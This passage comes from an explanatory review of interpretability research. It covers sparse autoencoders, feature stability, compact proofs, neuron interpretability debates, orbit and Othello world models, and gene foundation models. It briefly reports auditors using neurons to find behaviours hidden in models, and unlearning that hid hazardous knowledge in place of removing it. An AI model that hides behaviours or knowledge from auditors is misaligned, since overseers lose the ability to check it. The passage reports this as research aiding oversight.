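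### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Researchers can measure what a sparse autoencoder misses by running the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of a layer's real activations. Whatever the features fail to capture is then missing from the computation, and the model's loss usually rises. Many papers report the result as the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

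Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the loss recovered is 95%.

That figure can understate how much of the layer's work is missing. Setting activations to zero can wreck a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison, even if more than a twentieth of the work is lost. In a 2024 forum comment, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq suggested a harsher comparison, asking how much computing power it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. If every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2, a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 takes the model back to what a hundredth of the compute would have achieved.

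Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually left a language model performing no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. Leo Gao, who had trained autoencoders on GPT-4, agreed that "loss recovered" gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda pointed out that converting loss to compute is hard to do well because it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that kind of model. Bushnaq's estimate is two years old, and there seems to be no published update for today's large models.

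*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a very small model, with 33 million parameters, that writes children's stories. The paper uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one set of features. The loss recovered fell from above 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, twice the number of activations the model passes between layers, and more features would presumably improve the result.

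To test whether features act separately, the same researchers kept only the strongest feature's contribution at each neuron. A standard crosscoder kept only 10% of the performance it had with all its features. A crosscoder trained with a penalty for features that overlap at a neuron kept 63%. So in a standard crosscoder, much of the computation depends on how features combine, which a list of labels leaves out.

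A circuit diagram has a point for each feature and arrows that show how strongly each feature affects other features or the output. A complete diagram also includes unlabelled points for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, because that affects the output too. In 2025 Anthropic researchers replaced the neurons of an 18-layer language model with labelled features, and the substitute predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. Their diagrams of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each diagram covers one prompt, and the researchers warned that even the successful ones captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

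### Do two training runs find the same features?

If features are the real parts of a model's computation, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values.

They paired each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize the average similarity. They did this twice, once comparing the weights that detect each feature and once comparing the features' directions in the dictionary. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

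Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. About 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to label on average, but many had good labels. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether the label predicted when the feature was active. The matching feature in the other run responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. A researcher with only the other run's dictionary might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish these citations.

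The two dictionaries can both be right, because the husky's activations in the dog network could be written exactly as a wolf-like face plus snow, or as grass, a collar and snow. Training usually improves a dictionary in small steps until no small step helps, and there are many points where this can happen. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between dictionaries after longer training and less when the dictionaries were larger. Autoencoders that penalise feature strength, like the one for the dog network, were also more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

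Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, a few at a time and in varied enough combinations, then no other dictionary describes those activations as efficiently. Any smaller dictionary that is still exact must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement could save space with one word for the pair, but would need a clumsy phrase for a tree by itself, so separate words soon become more efficient.

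According to this theory, a small dictionary should contain the most common features, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text still shared between 26% and 59% of their features. An older method, which looks for the directions in which activations vary most, usually produced no matches and never more than 15%.

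Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, so their results may not hold for the inner layers of a model like Llama. The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest, since common features could recur across runs while rare ones depend on the run. Paulo and Belrose's data only partly support this, because the most active features tended to appear in every run, but many of the unshared features were also often active.

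Even if atomic features exist, there may be very many of them. Peng and colleagues expect far more features than activations. They looked for features at different levels of detail, such as places and the larger regions that contain them, and found the most in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 entries.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Reconstruction error measures how much a set of features misses, but not how simple the explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that measures both. The test turns an understanding of a network into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A good understanding should give a short proof, and the accuracy it proves should be close to the network's true accuracy.

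In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single attention layer, which gives every input a weight and adds up the weighted contributions. The trained models gave larger numbers more weight, with each increase of one multiplying the weight by about 3.4, and then copied the number with the most weight. For the numbers 9, 20, 22 and 5, the 22 gets about 92% of the weight and the 20 gets nearly all the rest.

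No one needs this explanation to prove how accurate a model is, because there are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can run them all. At the other extreme, it takes no work to prove that the accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs in between and measured their length by the amount of arithmetic a computer has to do. These are averages over all 151 models:

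| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose a model correctly picks out 50 when the distracting numbers are all 20, and also when they are all 31. If the last number in the sequence stays the same, the model must also pick out 50 from a mixture of 20s and 31s. So the computer doesn't need to check the mixtures, which removes most of the work.

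The shortest proof replaces much of the model with the simple explanation that larger numbers get more weight. The proof must still account for the small irregularities this explanation leaves out, so it assumes they take the worst possible values. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but not make it false, because the proof treats the parts of the network that don't fit the explanation as possible sources of error.

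The guarantees also improved with better explanations. Gross and colleagues knew that some parts of the calculation hardly vary with one of the inputs, so they could replace those parts with an average plus a small correction. This raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of arithmetic. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention depended more purely on the size of the number, which the simple explanation described more faithfully.

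*Modular addition without black-boxes*, by Yip and colleagues, applies the method to the pizza network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it grades an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, regardless of who produced the explanation or how.

### Why small errors ruin the guarantee

The shortest proof guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time. Most of that gap comes from assuming the worst about the irregularities. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the signs are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel to a total of typically about 0.1, so the network is almost never wrong. In the worst case, every effect subtracts from the lead, for a total of 1, and the network gets the answer wrong. A proof has to allow for this case unless it shows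 that it can't happen.

The problem grows with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* derives a bound of this form for the error after layer $l$:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here $\delta_l$ is the new error from using features to describe layer $l$, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which that layer could multiply an error it receives. With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$ in every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and more than 10 after ten, though the real error may stay near 0.01 through all ten layers.

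Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. Its table of attention weights closely matches the simple explanation, with the main pattern about 600 times as strong as the next. But the table is the product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the full matrices would have fixed this, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

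They suspect that often there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors fail to build up. If so, a researcher could correctly understand what a network does and still have no short proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which would be easier to make but wouldn't rule out rare failures.

Writing each proof by hand is also slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a general method for building a proof from a crosscoder, so in principle software could produce the proof for any model that has a crosscoder. For the small story-writing model, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons, but the errors for the whole model are so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

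### Is there a short description to find?

The gap could remain because large networks are mostly collections of narrow habits, each useful in a few situations. The calculation about word counts makes this plausible, since any detail that slightly improves prediction also helps in training. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding and the K2-Horizon models' search for /workspace could both be such habits, and a person can describe each in a sentence. But if a network has millions of habits with little in common, even the shortest accurate description of it would be millions of sentences long.

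*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, takes the more hopeful view that networks have looked more tangled than they are because researchers used poor tools and misread the results. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Alzheimer's study, and had earlier helped develop the view he now rejects, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

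Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, rather than for mixtures of unrelated concepts.

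Cammarata argues that a neuron in a language model that seems to do several jobs usually started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one separates one job from two.

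Later work gives some support to parts of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though its inputs alone make it look like a mixture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models pack many concepts into few dimensions in the running total that layers read and add to, but not in the neurons.

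The essay also drew sharp criticism, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

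Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because a network made of readable parts can still be far too large to describe briefly. The best evidence on this comes from Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter for any given token. The test used a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%.

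*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, Google's open model family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has many more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models it tested, from 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3 and from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite. The model Goodfire used has one expert that handles every token, which Goodfire had left untouched. Counting that expert, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%.

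Suppose every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect ten-word label. The labels of the neurons needed for one token would total 2.9 million words, which would take more than a week to read without a break. Reading the labels of all the model's neurons, about 1.3 million, would take less than six weeks, far less than the three thousand years it would take to read one word for each of K2-Horizon's parameters. But the labels would leave out how the neurons affect one another, which is most of what the model's 27 billion parameters determine.

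inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure itself in a separate study. If it holds up, it will mean that people can understand nearly any part of a model they choose to look at. It won't shorten the list.

Short laws may still exist for networks in general. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such laws are emerging, for example about how loss falls as models grow. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure everything inside a network. They compare their approach to branches of physics that predict the average behaviour of many particles without following each one. Such a theory could predict how well a model will do after more training, but it would not contain the facts the model learned about Paris or huskies.

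### When an incomplete explanation is enough

Simon and colleagues don't want their theory to describe everything, because a map with every detail of the world would be as big as the world. Whether the missing detail matters depends on what people want the explanation for.

A partial explanation can establish that something is present in a model. If changing the postcode flips the bank's decisions, the network uses postcodes, even if we know little about the rest of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons this way to examine models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The neurons helped show that most of the forgetting methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neurons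 generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Showing that a model doesn't do something is much harder than showing that it does. Some researchers once hoped that a list of all a model's features would let them check that it "will never lie". That requires a complete list, and no dictionary can be complete if a third of its features don't appear in eight other runs. A bank that has to show its network doesn't use ethnicity would also need a complete list. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

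People can also keep the model running to catch the cases that an explanation gets wrong. If the bank decides by a written rule but also runs the network, it can send every disagreement to a loan officer. At 99.9% agreement, the officer would review ten of every 10,000 applications. The bank gives up the option of switching the network off, which was one attraction of having a rule, but it no longer has to guess where the two differ. This doesn't catch cases where the rule and the network make the same mistake.

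Sometimes the computation that a short explanation leaves out doesn't matter. Lemos and colleagues could discard their network once they had Newton's law, because the formula predicted the orbits better than the network did.

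## Does what is found in a model hold true of the world?

Lemos and colleagues recognised their formula as Newton's, but an unfamiliar law extracted from a model could mislead people about the world. The model may predict accurately by relying on a pattern that holds only in its data, or on one that holds everywhere but isn't causal. Orbits are useful for studying this problem because researchers already know the correct law and can check whether an accurate model has learned it.

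### Accurate orbits, meaningless forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions well. Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would learn Newton's theory. Developers in many sciences are counting on something similar. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Peter Chang describes people who train a model to predict data from their field and hope that it "acquires some knowledge of the domain itself".

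The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On systems not used in training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

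They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. For the planets of our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 other systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that connected its predictions with the two masses and the distance $r$. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The researchers ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including these two:

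$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which predicts the force from the two most similar cases in its training data. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

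Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This probably goes too far, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, whose predictions are a single function of its input. If no short formula fits that function, the search will return whichever formula happens to fit the noise in each sample. The results are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they do little to show that the network contains five other laws.

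### Testing what a model learns easily

The researchers devised an "inductive bias probe" to test for more than one law at a time. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. Christiano was worried about this tendency in neural networks. The probe measures it by giving a trained model many small new tasks.

Suppose a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line and at each step goes left, goes right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. A network has learned to predict legal steps from lists of steps that don't include the positions. To find out whether it groups the lists by final position, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled lists, and record the labels it gives to other lists. They repeat this with 100 random labellings. If the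 network groups lists by position, it should give "right, right, left" and "right, stay" the same label as each other under every labelling.

Two measures summarise the results. Here "state" means the position:

$$\text{R-IB} = P(\text{same label} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad \text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\text{same label} \mid \text{different states})$$

R-IB is low when a network treats lists that end in the same place as different, and D-IB is low when it confuses lists that end in different places. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Since two positions get the same random label half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. On the line with five positions, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal step, yet it scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for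 D-IB. A version of the probe for continuous quantities gave a similar result for the orbit network, which often made different predictions for solar systems in nearly the same state.

The researchers also tested networks on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's. The networks were trained on 20 million games, written only as lists of the squares played. The move the transformer ranked highest was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, where the state is the whole board, it scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer of the same design that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to play had not made the network any better at tracking the state of the board.

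Different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks were especially likely to confuse such boards. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. This makes sense because the original task required knowing only enough of the board to tell which moves are legal.

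The networks had probably learned more about the board than their low probe scores suggest. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers to predict which player had more discs, the one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that was not. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state.

### Retraining a model changes it

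The probe shows what a model does after further training, which may differ from what it stored beforehand. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to see how much this matters. They left the network as it was and fitted a linear probe, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. They compared it with retraining on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the original training data:

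| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of activations, network unchanged | 0.91 | 25% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Retraining had destroyed information. Individual neurons tracked a planet's speed and its distance from the star less closely afterwards, though they tracked mass as well as before. Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so a network could do well by taking shortcuts. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has one star, but it fits the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues got those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

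Retraining can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on a simulation of exploding stars, which none of them had learned to predict well. The unchanged activations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the energy of the gas. Full retraining raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the answer during the test.

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that a model can have knowledge it doesn't apply. They gave three language models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's position at 450 moments and a number for ten of those moments, and asked for the missing numbers. The numbers were forces, but the researchers didn't say so. Any of these models could have written out Newton's law on request, yet most of the answers were poor.

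In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found similar evidence in a network trained on Othello. They used probes to read the board from the network's activations. When they changed the board recorded there, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. So a network can use a representation of the board while playing and still not rely on it when learning something new.

Finding the force in a network's activations is not the same as finding Newton's law. Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the output of their linear probe and got $1/r^2$ plus a term that depended on the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law multiplies the masses together and has no extra term. The researchers describe their formula as an approximation, and they had used the true forces to fit the probe.

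### An ellipse or a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers. These numbers started out random, so nothing in the lists initially indicated that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the published network's lists with a weighted sum. The fit was rough, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly would have difficulty calculating the distance between two bodies, though it might store positions in some less direct way.

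They trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, using exact coordinates with a little added noise so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use, and measured how well a weighted sum of its activations could recover either the force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
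|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, which are enough to calculate the force on it and its next position by Newton's method. With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, as Kepler might have. The networks given longer histories made better forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

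This is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract laws from the best available model. Researchers who trained many of these networks and kept the most accurate one would have kept the one with the ellipse. They would have extracted something true of the planets, but it wouldn't help them predict the path of a rocket firing its engine, or of a planet when another star passes close by.

It also makes Internò's result harder to interpret. The force was fairly easy to read even from the networks that seemed to fit ellipses, perhaps because the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it largely determine the force. A network could therefore show the correlation of 0.91 without calculating a force to make its predictions.

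### Gene models that know pathways but not causes

Laboratories can check individual claims about the cell, though no one has a complete theory of it to compare a model with. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models, each trained on gene activity in roughly 30 million cells. They learned to predict part of a cell's gene activity from the rest, and one hope was that they would also learn which genes control which.

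In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and compared the features with five biological databases. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of features matched known biology, such as a group of genes that work together in cell division. Geneformer used at least some of these features in its predictions. Setting one of them to zero typically changed the model's predictions about the genes in its group 2.4 times as much as its predictions about other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, possibly because the study had to use placeholder values for gene activity.

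Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer represents which genes each transcription factor controls. Transcription factors are proteins that turn particular genes up or down. He ran the model on cells from a laboratory experiment that had suppressed individual genes, including those for 48 transcription factors. If Geneformer represents what a factor controls, the features that changed when the factor was suppressed should have involved those genes. This happened for three of the 48 factors. With an autoencoder trained on cells from several tissues, it happened for five, but none of the original three was among them, so the successes look like chance. The test had limited power, because the database of known targets is incomplete and an average of only 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene. Kendiukhov ran it only on Geneformer.

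A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), covers both models. Kendiukhov removed features in early layers, recorded how features in later layers responded, and used these links to predict how suppressing one gene in the laboratory would affect another. Laboratory experiments covered 282,250 of the gene pairs. The predicted direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted size had almost no relation to the measured size (correlation 0.038). For 36 of 599 suppressed genes, the predicted targets responded more than other genes at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 30.

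The two models have different designs but shared 1,142 links between biological processes, more than ten times as many as expected by chance. But predictions that drew on the shared links were right only 57.3% of the time, barely more often than other predictions. Two models can agree because they learned from similar data, in which case they also share the limits of those data.

All of these links came from interventions, which are usually the best evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model. But removing a feature from Geneformer tests only the model, so it doesn't show whether the same link exists in a cell.

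The models' weakness may be part of the problem. Researchers at Microsoft found that single-cell foundation models performed poorly without further training, and that simpler methods could do better. A stronger model might capture more biology, but it could still make very accurate predictions about cells without learning what controls what.

### Why prediction doesn't require the cause

Kendiukhov's explanation is that the models learned co-expression, meaning which genes tend to be active in the same cells. Suppose the activities of genes A and B have a correlation of 0.8 across millions of cells, and we measure each as a number of standard deviations from its average. Perhaps A drives B, or B drives A, or some other gene drives both. If the relationships are linear with ordinary bell-curve noise, all three arrangements can produce exactly the same measurements of A and B:

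| What happens in the cell | Best prediction of B from A | Change in B if a laboratory lowers A by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.8 × A | −0.8 |
| B drives A | 0.8 × A | 0 |
| Another gene drives both | 0.8 × A | 0 |

A model trained on these cells needs only the middle column. More cells of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rows. Measurements of other genes sometimes help, and so do experiments that change A. Kendiukhov suggests training models to predict the results of such experiments.

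Many different models can predict the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this wider problem the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman gave it in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. An explanation of one model describes the regularities that this model uses, but an equally accurate model may use different ones. The bank could have two networks that are equally accurate on past loans, one relying on income and the other on postcodes.

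Researchers can use this by training several models and comparing their explanations. If an accurate model doesn't use a pattern, the pattern isn't needed to fit the data. But a pattern that appears in every model may still be only a correlation, like the 0.8 in the table.

Doing well at a task is even weaker evidence than predicting well that what a model has learned is true of the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied AI systems that learn an internal simulator of their surroundings and control simple simulated machines, such as a cart that has to balance a pole. Systems that learned from images could earn high rewards even though their simulators became inaccurate within a few steps. When one of these systems had to plan with its simulator alone, its performance fell sharply on two of the three machines, which suggests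 that other parts of the system had been making up for the simulator's errors. An account of how poles swing extracted from that simulator would have been misleading, however well the system balanced the pole.

### Should mechanisms be built in?

This is why Posner and colleagues want models to form mechanisms during training. They borrow an old example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. The pole explains the shadow, but not the reverse. A model that only has to predict can use either calculation.

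They define a mechanism as a set of entities together with the activity that changes them. In their view, a good explanation covers as many observations as possible with a small collection of mechanisms that the model can reuse in new combinations. A law of physics is then a mechanism that applies exceptionally widely.

Some evidence suggests that physical structure helps. Lemos and colleagues recovered gravitation from a network with Newton's other laws built in. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forecasting a pendulum from a pair of images. A standard network predicted future image features and converted them into angles, while an energy-based method learned an energy function and calculated the motion from it. Over 20 seconds of forecasts, the typical error was 0.88 radians (about 50 degrees) for the standard network and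 0.22 radians (about 13 degrees) for the energy-based method. Transformers trained on orbits also made better forecasts if they had learned to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. However, Christou and colleagues warn that a network can get better at reporting physical quantities without getting better at long forecasts.

All of these experiments used physics that people already knew. Christou and colleagues supplied true accelerations during training and fixed the form of the kinetic energy in advance. Liu and colleagues needed to build in much less, only a limit of two past positions. But they chose two because Newton's mechanics requires two, and the limit made the forecasts worse. Someone who didn't know the law and judged networks by their accuracy would have removed the limit. Posner and colleagues hope to rely on more general pressures, such as a preference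 for a few reusable parts. Their proposal is still a blueprint, and whether a network built this way would find an unknown law hasn't been tested.

They call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. Internò and Liu found much of the force information in an unchanged network and obtained an almost exact representation of force with a modest change to training, so the example now looks less stark. These results still support a weaker version of Posner's claim, that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model contains a mechanism, but they don't show that extraction fails when a model does contain one.

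### Treating the pattern as a hypothesis

Other researchers accept that a model may have learned only correlations, and they treat anything they extract from it as a hypothesis. The theorem about knots began as one, and it would still be true if the network had been right by accident. In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede defended this use of opaque models by separating the discovery of an idea from its justification. In his view, nobody needs to understand how a network suggested an idea if the reasons for believing it come from somewhere else.

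Some claims need more demanding evidence than others. A diagnostic test needs only a pattern that reliably accompanies a disease, so the open question about the Pleiades result is whether fragment length tracks Alzheimer's or some other difference between the two groups of people. A drug has to act on a cause, so a company developing one would need to know what happens when someone changes the pattern.

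This approach also depends on the model suggesting reasonably good hypotheses, because tests are expensive. Kendiukhov's circuits produced 975,369 predictions about pairs of genes. If the predicted directions were right 56.4% of the time, a laboratory that tested 1,000 of them would confirm about 564, compared with about 500 for random guesses, and few laboratories would pay for so small an improvement.

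Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something in the world through a model they don't understand. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that they can, and that the real obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. In one of her examples, doctors can learn from an opaque network that recognises skin cancer because medicine already has a great deal of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to the disease. She contrasts this with a network that was said to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers saw the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but there was little evidence that the network was detecting the effects of those hormones.

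Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that explaining why something happens is more demanding, and that our poor understanding of deep networks does limit how far we can use them to explain the world.

The single-cell studies favour Sullivan's emphasis on evidence. Kendiukhov examined the inside of two models, matched tens of thousands of their features to known biology and traced how features affect one another, but still couldn't reliably predict what suppressing a gene would do. The orbit networks support Räz and Beisbart's case. Someone who knew only that a network predicted planets very accurately couldn't tell whether it represented an ellipse or a force, so they wouldn't know which claim about planets to test.

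## What would make an extracted explanation trustworthy?

Testing an extracted claim on planets or patients can be slow and expensive, but further experiments on the model can catch many mistakes beforehand. Researchers have learned which experiments to run largely by drawing wrong conclusions first. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that neuroscientists had already faced many of the same problems in studying brains, and draw a set of principles from both fields.

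### Could the claim turn out to be false?

The feature label "related to winter" fits snow, skis, huskies and Christmas trees, so almost any photograph that activates the feature seems to confirm it. "Responds to snow but not to other white surfaces" is a better label because a photograph of a white wall would refute it if it activated the feature.

A vague prediction also makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for a success. Goodfire treated the unusual bend at 167 base pairs as a match with known biology, but a chance match was more likely if either a minimum or a peak in curvature would have counted.

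A precise claim also specifies which cases it covers and what counts as an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about statistical mistakes in the field, treats an explanation $e$ as a simple stand-in that should answer questions about the network, and grades it by its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q)\big]$$

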